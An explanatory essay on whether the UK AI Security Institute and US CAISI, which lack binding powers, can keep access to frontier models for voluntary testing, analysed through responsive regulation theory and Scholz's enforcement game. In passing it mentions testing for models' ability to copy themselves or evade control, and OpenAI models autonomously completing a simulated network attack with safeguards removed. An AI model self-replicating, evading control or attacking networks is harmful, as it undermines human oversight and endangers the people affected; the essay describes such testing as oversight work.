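# Responsive regulation and voluntary frontier AI testing: can government bodies without binding powers keep access to models?

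## Government AI testing bodies and the powers they lack

Frontier models are among the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. In voluntary frontier AI testing, developers let government specialists examine these models, often before release, although no law requires them to. The two main testing bodies are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither can license a model, ban it or fine its developer.

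Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out the theory of responsive regulation in a 1992 book. In their account, a regulator should begin with persuasion, and firms tend to cooperate because they know that tougher measures will follow if persuasion fails. AISI and CAISI can persuade firms, but they have no tougher measures of their own.

### What a test involves

A pre-deployment test takes place after a developer has trained a model and before the public can use it. Testers look for abilities that could do serious harm and for weaknesses in the safeguards, the refusals and filters that should stop people from using those abilities. The AI Security Institute lists subjects including cyber attacks, the strength of safeguards, alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend), influence on people's views, and a model's ability to copy itself or evade control.

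For a cyber test in late 2026, AISI spent five months designing, building and securing "Zero Energy", a simulation of the computer network of a fictional company with sensitive research to protect. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), two OpenAI models completed the test, one in just over five hours without human help. The models ran without the safeguards that normally keep them from assisting in attacks. No human team defended the network, and one might have stopped them, so the result may overstate what they could do against a staffed company. AISI nonetheless regards the result as a minimum, because the models carried out original security research of a kind it had not seen before.

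Testing safeguards can lead developers to fix flaws. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to an article from CEPA, a think tank. The article's author holds a Google-sponsored policy fellowship at CEPA, and AISI tests Google's models. Outsiders can seldom check such accounts. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) noted that AISI often withholds its results, and any information about whether companies acted on them, for security and intellectual property reasons.

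### Degrees of model access

How much a test can reveal depends on the model access the developer gives the testing body. The most limited access is through the public interface, which is the chat window or API that any customer can use. A testing body needs no special arrangement to use it but must wait until the model is released, when the public is already exposed to any problems the testers find.

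Testers with access to an early version of a model can report a problem while the developer still has time to fix it. They normally reach the model through the developer's servers. However, developers may keep adjusting a model until the day of release, so the released version can differ from the one tested.

A version with its safeguards removed answers another question. A tester who asks an ordinary model for help with a nerve agent learns mainly how well it refuses. With the refusals and filters off, the tester learns what the model could contribute, which is also what a user would get who had found a way around the safeguards. Developers "frequently" supply such versions to CAISI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the US measurement and standards agency to which CAISI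 belongs.)

Internal documents and conversations with a developer's staff can reveal what testing alone would miss, such as how the company trained the model and what its own tests found. AISI claims that its close collaborations with developers give it "privileged access" to their methods, though it does not list what that access covers.

The deepest form of access is to the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up the model. Whoever holds them can run the model on their own machines, study its inner workings and alter it. TIME reports that the British government asked for weights in 2023 and the developers refused. The weights were their most valuable property, and if one government had them, others would ask, including undemocratic ones. Officials soon concluded that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they dropped the request.

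Testing on a developer's servers also raised the worry that company staff might watch the tests and adjust the model to pass them. As a compromise, the developers agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves. This protects the tests only as far as AISI can trust the developers' promise. A developer can also end remote access at any moment. Unless a government holds an unreleased model's weights, it can test the model only for as long as the developer allows.

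### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI began as a task force of officials modelled on Britain's COVID-19 vaccine unit. In May 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each to agree to give the task force access to models before release. Sunak turned the task force into the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, around the time of the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Pre-deployment testing was under way by February 2024, according to a progress report from the AI Security Institute.

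The UK government gave the institute its present name in February 2025. A month later, it opened the first research fund under that name. It emphasised national security and the misuse of AI, and presented public confidence in the technology as a way to speed up adoption and growth. The institute's stated mission is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI.

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). It is therefore part of a ministry, and no statute gives it powers of inspection. Its resources are larger than that status might suggest. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority use of public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. In October 2026 the government announced an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges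 more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is nearly twice the yearly figure, though it may cover more than one year.

According to DSIT's annual report (2026), AISI has tested more than 30 advanced models. Some of those tests came after release. TIME reported that at least three of the 16 models AISI had tested by January 2025 were frontier models tested before launch, including Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

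AISI also funds outside research, with contributions from some of the companies whose models it tests. The UK government announced £5.6 million from OpenAI, and further support from Microsoft, for the institute's Alignment Project in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI's contribution is small compared with AISI's public funding.

### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

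The American body started as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established within NIST, part of the Commerce Department, after the president's 2023 executive order on AI. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* connects the removal of the word "safety" with a wider change of policy. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its known agreements with developers predate the latest renaming.

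According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's official mission is to be the industry's main federal contact for testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, focusing on demonstrable risks such as cyber attacks and biological or chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' AI systems and represents the United States abroad to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. This last duty is less usual for a body that tests products, and it means the centre speaks up to other governments for the developers whose models it examines.

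The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has also had trouble keeping a director. The administration hired one in April 2026 and fired him within days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. Arvind Raman, who became acting director, was already running the parent institute, as Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* and the Associated Press reported. By November the centre had stopped publishing its research, and its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

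Still, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on models that remained unreleased. This total is not directly comparable to AISI's count of 30 models, because one model can go through several evaluations.

### What the agreements contain

CAISI's predecessor signed its first agreements, memorandums of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes each as a framework for access to the company's major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then, MeriTalk reported, it had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. The newer agreements allow testing in classified settings, and evaluators from other parts of the government may take part.

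In the UK, DSIT refers to access agreements with "the major frontier developers", which CEPA identifies as OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute has also announced a memorandum with Google DeepMind on joint research, which is not the same as a commitment to provide models.

NIST's two announcements and DSIT's brief account include no terms on the agreements' duration, confidentiality or withdrawal. Memoranda of understanding usually record intentions and seldom create legally enforceable duties, so a developer that withdrew may not be in breach. The renegotiation in Washington also suggests that the terms can change when the government changes.

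A second American channel is no more transparent. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It provides for a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for developers to share the highest-scoring models. National security agencies have 30 days to review a model but no authority to approve or block its launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The White House completed the framework in August but had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

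### Access, direction and sanction

A legislature can grant a testing body three kinds of power separately, but discussions of whether a body "has powers" tend to treat them as one. Access power is the legal power to obtain a model or information about it. Direction power is the power to order or forbid an action, such as a release. Sanction power is the power to punish.

A food inspector working for an English local council has all three powers. She can enter a restaurant kitchen without an appointment, look through its records and take samples. If the kitchen is dirty, she can order the owner to clean it by a set date, and if the danger is immediate, she can close it, subject to a court's approval. An owner who ignores her faces prosecution by the council and a fine. Most visits end with a conversation and some advice, but both she and the owner know that she could use these powers.

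AISI has none of these powers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that it cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. In the autumn of 2026, it lost early access for 17 days after the White House asked developers to hold new models back. AISI also cannot impose decisions on companies. If its testers find a dangerous flaw, they can tell the developer and ministers, but the developer decides what to do. Companies face no fine for refusing to cooperate. The government's language is consistent with these limits. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published in December 2026, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

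CAISI also lacks binding powers. It gets models through voluntary agreements, and the executive order of June 2026 gives it no control over releases. The order may not be read as authorising compulsory licences, preclearance or permits, according to The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. The Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of, does have coercive powers, and it briefly imposed export restrictions that affected Anthropic in June 2026, according to Financial Express. CAISI's testers cannot use those powers on their own.

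Legislation could grant the three powers separately. With only the power of access, AISI could demand a model and report on it, but could not stop the developer from releasing it. With only the power of direction, it could block a release, but might have to do so without having examined the model. Current legislative proposals differ on which powers to create and who should hold them.

Of the three powers, access matters first. A food inspector without legal powers could still buy a meal and send it to a laboratory, but an unreleased model is not on sale, so a testing body that cannot require access must wait for the developer to offer it. The developer has reasons to hesitate. Every additional person with access increases the risk of a leak, testing takes time while competitors prepare their own releases, and the findings may justify a delay or embarrass the developer if they become public.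 Why, then, would a developer give such a body access, and will it still do so when the test is inconvenient?

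## How responsive regulation and the enforcement pyramid work

Ayres and Braithwaite built the theory in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) from a mathematical model of enforcement by the political scientist John Scholz and from Braithwaite's fieldwork among inspectors and managers. Both concern agencies that enforce laws on matters such as pollution, mine safety and nursing homes. AISI and CAISI have no law to enforce, so the theory applies to them only with some adjustment.

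### Punishment or persuasion

Officials and scholars had long disagreed about how to get companies to obey regulatory law. Some held that companies comply only when penalties make breaking the law unprofitable, and others that most companies will comply if an inspector explains what the law requires and gives them time to act. Ayres and Braithwaite observed that most regulators favoured persuasion, while most academics who studied regulation favoured punishment. The academics tended to suspect regulatory capture, in which a public body comes to serve the industry it oversees, and the regulators tended to think the academics did not know how to get results.

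Braithwaite's fieldwork suggested that each side was right about some firms, and sometimes about the same firm at different times. In places where the government never prosecuted nursing homes, profit-making owners still often agreed to expensive improvements. When he asked why, they said that it was the law, or that the inspector was right about what the residents needed. Other owners set a very low minimum of care and took whatever profit remained. Some inspectors thought one administrator was caring, while others thought she was tyrannical. After watching her for three days, Braithwaite concluded that she was both, and that she could also be coldly economic.

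If managers have such mixed motives, some will ignore a regulator that only persuades because they calculate that they can do so safely. But a regulator that mostly punishes offends managers who would have complied anyway, and they stop making an effort beyond what the rules demand. Firms teach one another how to resist in court and look for loopholes, and the government writes ever more detailed rules to close them. Punishment is also expensive, and Ayres and Braithwaite remark that a highly punitive mining inspectorate will spend more time in court than in mines. They add that regulators must rely heavily on persuasion in industries where technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, which is also true of frontier AI.

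They also cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked on American price controls during the Second World War. He thought about 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule and 5 per cent would try to evade it. The remaining 75 per cent would probably obey, but only if they believed the government would punish the 5 per cent. The estimate fits the theory, but it rests on one official's experience. *Building Better Compliance*, published by the Texas Law Review, calls it an "oft-quoted aphorism" and criticizes corporate enforcement for still relying too much on hunches.

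### Scholz's enforcement game

In *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement*, Scholz (1984) asked whether a firm that cared only about its costs would ever cooperate with a regulator. He treated enforcement as a game that a firm and an agency play over many rounds. In each round, the firm either complies or evades, and the agency, without knowing the firm's choice, is either flexible or strict. A flexible agency overlooks technical violations and accepts cheaper ways of reaching the law's goal, while a strict one enforces every rule to the letter and prosecutes.

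Scholz illustrated the game with two pollution cases from California. In one district, a firm and the agency agreed on production changes that cut emissions further, and at lower cost, than the scrubber (a device for cleaning waste gases) that the law required. In another district, a firm fought a similar rule for years, then installed the smallest scrubber the law allowed and ran it as little as it could. Scholz estimated the results of these two cases and made up figures for the two remaining combinations.

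| Firm | Agency | Firm's payoff | Yearly cost to the firm | Pollution removed per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evades | Flexible | T (temptation) | $1 million | 50 tons |
| Complies | Flexible | R (reward) | $2 million | 100 tons |
| Evades | Strict | P (punishment) | $3 million | 75 tons |
| Complies | Strict | S (sucker) | $4 million | 125 tons |

The firm does best when it deceives a trusting agency (T). It does worst when it pays for its own cleaner method and the agency then insists on the scrubber as well (S).

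If the two sides meet only once, they will not cooperate. Evading saves the firm $1 million whether the agency is flexible or strict, so the firm evades. Being strict removes 25 more tons whatever the firm does, so the agency is strict. They end up in a legal battle that costs the firm $3 million and removes 75 tons, although both would have preferred to cooperate, which would have cost the firm $2 million and removed 100 tons. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma.

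When the agency and the firm expect to deal with each other again, the agency can use tit-for-tat. It starts out flexible, becomes strict in the round after the firm evades, and stays strict until the firm complies. The firm then has to weigh what it gains by evading now against how the agency will treat it later.

The result depends on how much weight the firm gives to the next encounter. In Scholz's model this weight, w, is a number between 0 and 1. It is what a payoff in the next round is worth to the firm today, as a fraction of the same payoff now, multiplied by how likely the firm thinks a next round is. If a firm values next year's money at 90 per cent of this year's and sees a 70 per cent chance of dealing with the agency again, its w is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. If it believes this is the last encounter, its w is zero.

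To see how large w must be, suppose that T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, where a higher number is better for the firm. The firm can choose between three plans.

If it complies in every round, it receives R each time, but each payoff counts w times as much as the one before. The total is R + wR + w²R + …, which equals R/(1 − w).

It can evade in every round. It receives T once, while the agency is still flexible, and P in all later rounds. The total is T + wP/(1 − w). Steady compliance is worth more than this if

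w > (T − R)/(T − P).

The top of the fraction is what the firm gains by evading a flexible agency once. The bottom is how much worse off an evader becomes when the agency turns strict. With these numbers, the fraction is 2/4, so w must be greater than one half.

Or it can alternate. It evades a flexible agency and receives T, then complies under a strict agency and receives S, which makes the agency flexible again. The total is (T + wS)/(1 − w²). Steady compliance is worth more than this if

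w > (T − R)/(R − S).

The denominator here is the cost of the round in which the firm makes amends. With these numbers, the fraction is 2/3.

The firm must prefer compliance to both constant evasion and alternation, so w must be greater than two thirds, the larger of the two fractions. Under tit-for-tat, the agency responds only to the firm's last move, so the firm always faces an agency that is about to be either flexible or strict. The political scientist Robert Axelrod had shown that if neither of those plans does better than compliance against tit-for-tat, no other plan does.

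| Weight on the next round (w) | Always comply | Always evade | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 0.8 | 15.0 | 9.0 | 13.9 |

At a weight of 0.6, a firm does worse by always evading than by always complying, but it does better still by alternating between the two. An agency would see the firm reform after each offence, then offend again once pardoned. At exactly two thirds, complying and alternating are both worth 9, so the firm has no reason to prefer either.

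Scholz then considered a firm that has evaded and is thinking of complying instead. It must comply for one round under a strict agency before the agency becomes flexible. To account for this, he required w to exceed the larger of (T − R)/(R − S) and (P − S)/(T − P). With the numbers above, the second fraction is one quarter, so the threshold remains two thirds. In his pollution example, the threshold is one half. He estimated w for an average industrial company at about 0.8, based on what such companies paid for capital and the near certainty that they would deal with the agency again. He concluded that most firms would find it cheaper to cooperate.

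In another of Scholz's examples, the threshold starts at 0.67 and falls to 0.23 if flexible treatment reduces a firm's costs by 10 per cent. Penalties that are more lenient on cooperative firms lower it almost as much, to 0.24. In that calculation, the overall size of the penalty doesn't matter, only how much less a cooperative firm pays than an evasive one. Raising the cost of compliance from $9,400 to $9,550 increases the threshold to 0.92, which few firms would meet. An agency that relies on cooperation therefore has to limit what it asks for. The British government may have run into this limit in 2023, when developers who had agreed to testing refused to hand over their models' weights.

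If the agency can never be strict, the firm receives T in every round, and no value of w makes compliance the better choice. Scholz considers an agency that is always flexible because it depends on the industry's political support, and he calls the result the enforcement equivalent of capture. An agency without powers would be in the same position because it has no means of being strict.

That conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that T is greater than R, which Scholz assumes because firms that gained from complying would do so without regulation. A developer that found government testing useful enough would therefore not face the dilemma. The second is that the firm expects evasion to lead to a penalty, which lowers P. The penalty does not have to come from the agency, because courts, prosecutors and politicians also affect the firm's payoffs in the model.

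### From a switch to a pyramid

Scholz assumed that firms want only to minimise their costs. Braithwaite had reached similar advice from the view that managers also want to be law-abiding and to think of themselves as responsible people. Braithwaite's *Convergence in Models of Regulatory Strategy* (1990) argues that both accounts support regulation that is "contingently tough and forgiving". This approach makes cooperation worthwhile for a selfish firm and avoids insulting a well-meaning one. The shared advice is useful because an inspector can seldom be sure which kind of firm she is dealing with.

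But tit-for-tat gives the agency only two responses, and the strict one may be hard to use in practice. Many agencies have had only one serious power, to suspend or withdraw a licence. A broadcasting regulator with only that power can hardly take a television station off the air for a late report or a misleading advertisement. The public would find it unfair, and politicians would probably step in. The station's managers know this, so the threat has little effect on them.

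A severe penalty may deter a firm less than a mild one if the firm doubts that the agency will use it. Suppose that losing its licence would cost a firm $100 million, but the firm sees only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agency will revoke it. The expected cost is $100,000. A $1 million fine that the firm thinks has an even chance of being imposed has an expected cost of $500,000, five times as much. Ayres and Braithwaite compare this to criminal law, where juries will not convict for rape if it carries the death penalty and they think that sentence excessive.

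Their solution is the enforcement pyramid, a series of measures that become more severe and less frequent towards the top. In the original version, the agency takes these steps:

1. It tries to persuade the firm to comply.
2. If that fails, it sends a warning letter.
3. It imposes a civil penalty, usually a sum of money.
4. It brings a criminal prosecution.
5. It shuts the plant down or suspends the firm's licence for a time.
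6. It revokes the licence for good.

The width of each layer shows how much of the agency's enforcement happens there. Most cases should end at the bottom, with a conversation. The agency moves up only when the step below has failed, and it warns the firm first. The English food inspector described earlier has a small pyramid of this kind, which rises from advice to an order, then prosecution, then closure.

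The intermediate steps make the threat believable, because the agency can answer a modest offence with a modest penalty. They also make delay less attractive. When an agency negotiates over each violation, even a firm that would gain by complying may prefer to hold out, because doing so postpones its costs and may win concessions. Ayres and Braithwaite take this point from Laura Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, and reply that a firm facing a pyramid has less to gain by waiting, because penalties rise and inspections become more frequent while it waits.

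Besides deterring violations, the sanctions at the top of the pyramid let regulators deal with people who do not respond to incentives. Regulators told Braithwaite about nursing home owners who resented government interference so much that they let the authorities put them out of business rather than obey. Fines would not have protected their residents, but an agency can stop the harm by revoking the owner's licence, even when it cannot change the owner's mind.

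Ayres and Braithwaite propose a second pyramid for whole industries. At the bottom, the government lets an industry regulate itself. If this fails, it requires firms to write their own rules, which the state approves and enforces. The next level is ordinary regulation, under which officials may choose whether to punish a violation. At the top, they must punish violations. Industry associations often urge their members to cooperate at the lower levels, since failure may lead politicians to impose tougher regulation. The prospect of binding law if voluntary cooperation fails is a legislative threat. Unlike the threat of a fine, it applies to the whole industry, including firms that behaved well.

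### Coming back down

The agency must also be willing to become more lenient. Under strict tit-for-tat, once a firm complies, the agency treats it flexibly in the next round. Ayres and Braithwaite apply the same idea to the pyramid. They argue that when a firm makes reforms, the regulator should forgive it and treat it as though its responsible side had always been the real one.

Tit-for-tat gives a firm that has evaded once a reason to reform, because the regulator forgives it when it complies again. Scholz compares this with permanently denying flexible treatment to firms that cross some limit, which may discourage minor cheating but gives the blacklisted firms no reason to improve. Tit-for-tat consistently did well in Axelrod's computer tournaments, where strategies submitted by game theorists played one another for about 200 rounds at a time. Scholz says it succeeded because it never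 cheats first, retaliates at once, forgives quickly and is easy for the other side to recognise.

A regulator could also retaliate several times for each offence so that the firm remembers. The political theorist Robert Goodin thought this might work when dealings fall into separate episodes with a fresh start between them, as election campaigns do. Inspections follow a similar pattern when each ends with an agreed plan and the next comes a year or two later. Ayres and Braithwaite accept the comparison but reject the strategy for governments. A state that keeps punishing people who now obey the law will lose their respect, and business executives may hold grudges for longer than politicians do. Ayres and Braithwaite prefer patient escalation with plenty of warning, which can still end in a severe penalty if the firm does not comply.

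They also want regulators to use no more pressure than the case requires. They rely on psychological experiments, mostly with children and students, in which people who saw their good behaviour as the result of an obvious reward or punishment were less likely to continue it afterwards. Company directors work in a very different setting, and the experiments are weaker evidence for the theory than Braithwaite's observations of actual inspections. His interest in encouragement later led him to add a pyramid of supports, which offers increasing help and praise for good performance.

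### The benign big gun

When Peter Grabosky and Braithwaite classified 96 Australian agencies by how they enforced the law, they found one group that had enormous powers and almost never used them. The Reserve Bank could take over a private bank or seize gold. Oil and gas regulators could halt production on a rig at huge cost to its owner. Observers described the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal's usual method as "regulation by raised eyebrows", although it could end a broadcaster's business by revoking its licence.

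Ayres and Braithwaite call such a regulator a benign big gun. They suggest that the more severe the sanction at the top of the pyramid, the more often firms will settle matters at the bottom, and the less often the regulator will need the sanction. This is consistent with what they wrote about broadcasting licences, because a drastic power is hard to use on its own but becomes more credible at the end of a series of smaller steps, each of which the agency has shown it will take.

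The regulator should also avoid mentioning its power to punish. Ayres and Braithwaite imagine an employer who gives an employee $50 to buy flowers for a sick colleague. The employee feels trusted, even though both know that the employer could punish a theft. If the employer adds that anyone who keeps a penny will be fired, the employee no longer feels trusted. An inspector who opens with threats has the same effect on a manager who meant to comply.

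The evidence for the benign big gun is thin. The Australian survey could not measure whether the agencies achieved their goals, so it shows only that agencies with great powers were often gentle. Braithwaite described the idea as tentative and called for fieldwork to test it. The cooperation may also reflect capture. Agencies were more likely to be cooperative if they oversaw few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms and hired many inspectors from the industry. Scholz's game predicts cooperation in these conditions, but Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that capture is also most likely in them. Their remedy, tripartism, gives public interest groups a place in the process. AISI and CAISI, which deal repeatedly with a handful of developers, resemble these agencies except in their powers.

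### The conditions the theory needs

Responsive regulation works only if the firm and the regulator expect to meet again. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion will fail with a profit-seeking firm that deals with an agency only once, such as a foreign company that breaks customs rules on a single visit. More frequent contact helps. Scholz cites figures showing that the American workplace safety agency, known for strictness, had one inspector for every 1,515 sites, while California's milk and dairy inspectorate, known for being more cooperative, had one for every 63. Developers that release one frontier model after another can expect to meet the same testers many times, but they may care little about those future meetings if they doubt that the testing body will last. In Scholz's model, a firm that expects a change to make cooperation pointless stops cooperating some time before the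 change arrives. Firms close to bankruptcy also care little about future dealings with the regulator.

The regulator has to find out when a firm evades. Scholz represents poor detection as a longer wait between rounds. If a firm gives the next year a weight of 0.8 but the agency needs two years to discover what the firm did, the effective weight is 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this delay alone ends cooperation, because 0.64 is below the two thirds that cooperation requires. In AI testing, an open refusal is easy to see, but it is much harder to notice that a developer has held back an internal finding or changed the model between the test and the release.

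Both sides also need a clear, shared standard for what counts as compliance. It need not be a detailed rule, since much of the benefit of flexibility comes from letting firms reach a goal in their own way, but the agency must be able to say what level of effort will earn mild treatment. Misunderstandings can quickly turn into conflict. Ayres and Braithwaite describe an honest taxpayer who claims too large a deduction because he has misread the law. When the auditor treats him as a cheat, he gives up on complying and tries to win instead. The public descriptions of AISI's and CAISI's agreements do not state what a developer must provide and by when, so similar disputes could easily arise.

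Sanctions must be usable in practice. In Scholz's model, lenient courts, reluctant prosecutors and the hope of political help all make evasion more attractive, whatever the statute allows. Even an agency with a full set of powers may face firms that expect a minister to intervene before it reaches the third step of the pyramid.

Finally, firms will respond to tit-for-tat only if they recognise the pattern, and to a threat only if they believe it, whether or not the belief is accurate. Keith Hawkins, whose research Ayres and Braithwaite discuss, studied British water pollution inspectors in a period when the courts imposed trivial fines. The inspectors said little about the fines, emphasised the shame of appearing in court, and gave the impression that prosecution was bound to follow if a firm did nothing. This worked as long as no determined firm tested it. Regulators can also make themselves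 look weaker than they are. In 1987 the chairman of the Australian Broadcasting Tribunal complained that gaps in the law had made it "a toothless tiger", and a newspaper used the phrase in a headline, although the tribunal still had strong powers in other areas. AISI and CAISI could hardly bluff as the water inspectors did, because everyone involved knows that testing is voluntary.

### Baldwin and Black's objections

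In *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008), Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, legal scholars at the London School of Economics, report that many governments and regulators use the enforcement pyramid, including the Australian Tax Office, which developed its own version. They agree that the pyramid was a considerable advance on choosing either punishment or persuasion for every case, but they think it gives regulators too little help with the problems they actually face.

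Their research for the British environment ministry, which included 50 interviews with its staff, gave them plenty of examples. Fishing crews move around, land their catch at many places along the coast and under-report it. Inspectors can check only a small proportion of them, and no one knows how many offences go unnoticed. The pyramid describes what to do with a skipper who has broken the rules, but it gives much less guidance on how to find him, or on what to do when several agencies share the work and none has clear priorities.

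Baldwin and Black also question the order of the steps. If the risk is catastrophic, an agency may not have time to escalate from persuasion and may need to use a severe measure at once. This objection is especially strong for frontier AI. Suppose testers discover, a week before release, that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Sending a warning letter and waiting to see whether the developer responds could easily take longer than a week.

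Moving back down the pyramid may be harder than the theory implies. Once an agency has prosecuted a firm, they may be unable to return to friendly conversation, even if both would benefit. Baldwin and Black add that a constant threat from the top of the pyramid can make truly voluntary compliance impossible at the bottom. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this danger, so they wanted regulators to keep punishment in the background, but that is easier for an agency that has never had to punish anyone.

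Another objection is that the pyramid assumes firms pay attention to the regulator. Baldwin and Black point out that competition or industry culture often influences them more. If a regulator already knows that certain firms ignore advice, it wastes time and money by starting with advice. It should instead study the firms first and choose an opening step to suit each type. Baldwin and Black accept that regulators could combine this approach with the pyramid, as long as they stopped presuming that every case starts at the base.

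Baldwin and Black therefore want regulators to respond not only to whether a firm complies, but also to how people in the firm think and how it operates, what other institutions are involved, how different regulatory tools affect one another, whether the regulator's own methods are working, and how all of these change over time. They recognise this might be more analysis than a busy agency can manage.

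Ayres and Braithwaite had allowed for much of this 16 years earlier. In the opening chapter of their book, they describe responsiveness as "an attitude" rather than a fixed programme, and write that the best strategy depends on context, history and regulatory culture. Braithwaite had also said that his theory concerned the form of the pyramid and that the particular steps would vary. On this reading, a regulator is still responsive if it goes straight to a severe measure when lives are at stake, or if it adjusts its first step to the firm.

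That answers the charge that the pyramid is too rigid, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since almost any sensible decision could count as responsive. The book makes bolder claims elsewhere. Its second chapter proposes that tit-for-tat is the wisest strategy whether a firm puts money or responsibility first, and predicts that holding severe sanctions in reserve will produce more cooperation. Evidence could support or refute these claims, and the appeal to an attitude does not protect them from the objection about competition. A developer that fears losing its lead to a rival may pay little attention to a regulator's advice or smaller penalties. To change its decision, a sanction would have to harm it more than the delay would.

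## The case that cooperation without sanctions is fragile

AISI and CAISI have no sanctions with which to outweigh a developer's fear of losing its lead. Several researchers and parliamentary committees have therefore concluded that voluntary testing is insecure. In its strongest form, their argument has four premises:

1. A developer sometimes gains by withholding a model from testers or by ignoring what they find.
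2. A testing body cannot make the developer pay for doing so.
3. A developer that gains by refusing, and pays nothing for it, will sooner or later refuse.
4. Refusal is most tempting when the model is most likely to be dangerous.

If all four are true, cooperation lasts only while it suits the developer, and it fails in the cases where testing matters most.

Few people dispute that developers can gain by refusing access or that testing bodies cannot punish them for it. Acting on a finding can harm a developer's interests more than sharing the model does if it means postponing a launch. In September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* noted that AISI lacks statutory power.

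It is less certain that developers will use this freedom to refuse. An executive can do so in good faith, believing in testing but deciding that a particular launch cannot wait. Former employees told MPs about commercial pressures, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. Staff under such pressures are less likely to insist on a test that their managers want to skip.

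A developer's temptation to keep testers away from a model depends only partly on how dangerous the model is. A developer that expects testers to find something alarming has more reason to refuse them access, and its model most needs testing. But a developer may also skip a test because a rival is about to launch, even if its own model is harmless.

### A worked example

To illustrate, suppose a government test is worth 4 to a developer, because the testers may find flaws it has missed. In an ordinary release, the burden of sharing the model, in staff time, delay and the risk of a leak, is 3. In a contested release, a rival is about to launch and the test is likely to produce a damaging result, so the burden rises to 10.

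| | Ordinary release | Contested release |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the test to the developer | 4 | 4 |
| Cost of sharing the model | 3 | 10 |
| Net result of sharing | gain of 1 | loss of 6 |
| Developer's choice without a penalty | shares | withholds |
| Expected penalty needed to change that choice | none | at least 6 |

The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the developer's estimate of the chance of incurring it. A 20 per cent chance of a penalty of 30 gives an expected penalty of 6. At exactly 6, the developer has no reason to prefer sharing or not sharing, and above 6, sharing is the better choice. If the developer sees only a 5 per cent chance of incurring the penalty, the penalty must be 120 to give the same expected penalty.

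A testing body could threaten to stop testing the developer's later models, but in this example the threat is too weak to deter withholding. Each ordinary test brings the developer a net gain of 1. Suppose the developer gives each round a weight of 0.8 relative to the one before, which is Scholz's estimate for an average industrial company. Even if every later release is ordinary, all its future tests are together worth 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + … = 4, less than the 6 it saves by withholding the model now. The threat would work only if the weight were above 6/7, or about 0.86. The developer may also doubt that a testing body would turn models away, since the body exists to test them.

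Similar reasoning applies to acting on findings. If OpenAI's fixes to GPT-5 took less effort than dealing with the problems they prevented, it had no reason to refuse them. A finding that required months of further work before launch would be a harder test of its willingness to cooperate, and AISI could not order the delay.

### What a record of cooperation can show

A developer that shares every model, even against its own interests, would behave the same in ordinary releases as one that shares only when it gains. Only a contested release would reveal the difference, so 30 ordinary tests in a row would not help anyone tell the two apart.

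A long record of sharing models is informative if it includes contested cases, in which sharing was against the developer's immediate interest. If one release in ten is contested, the chance that 30 releases include none is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 per cent, so a developer that shared all 30 models almost certainly shared at least one contested model. But to draw this conclusion, an observer would need to know roughly how often contested releases occur and how many models the developer kept back.

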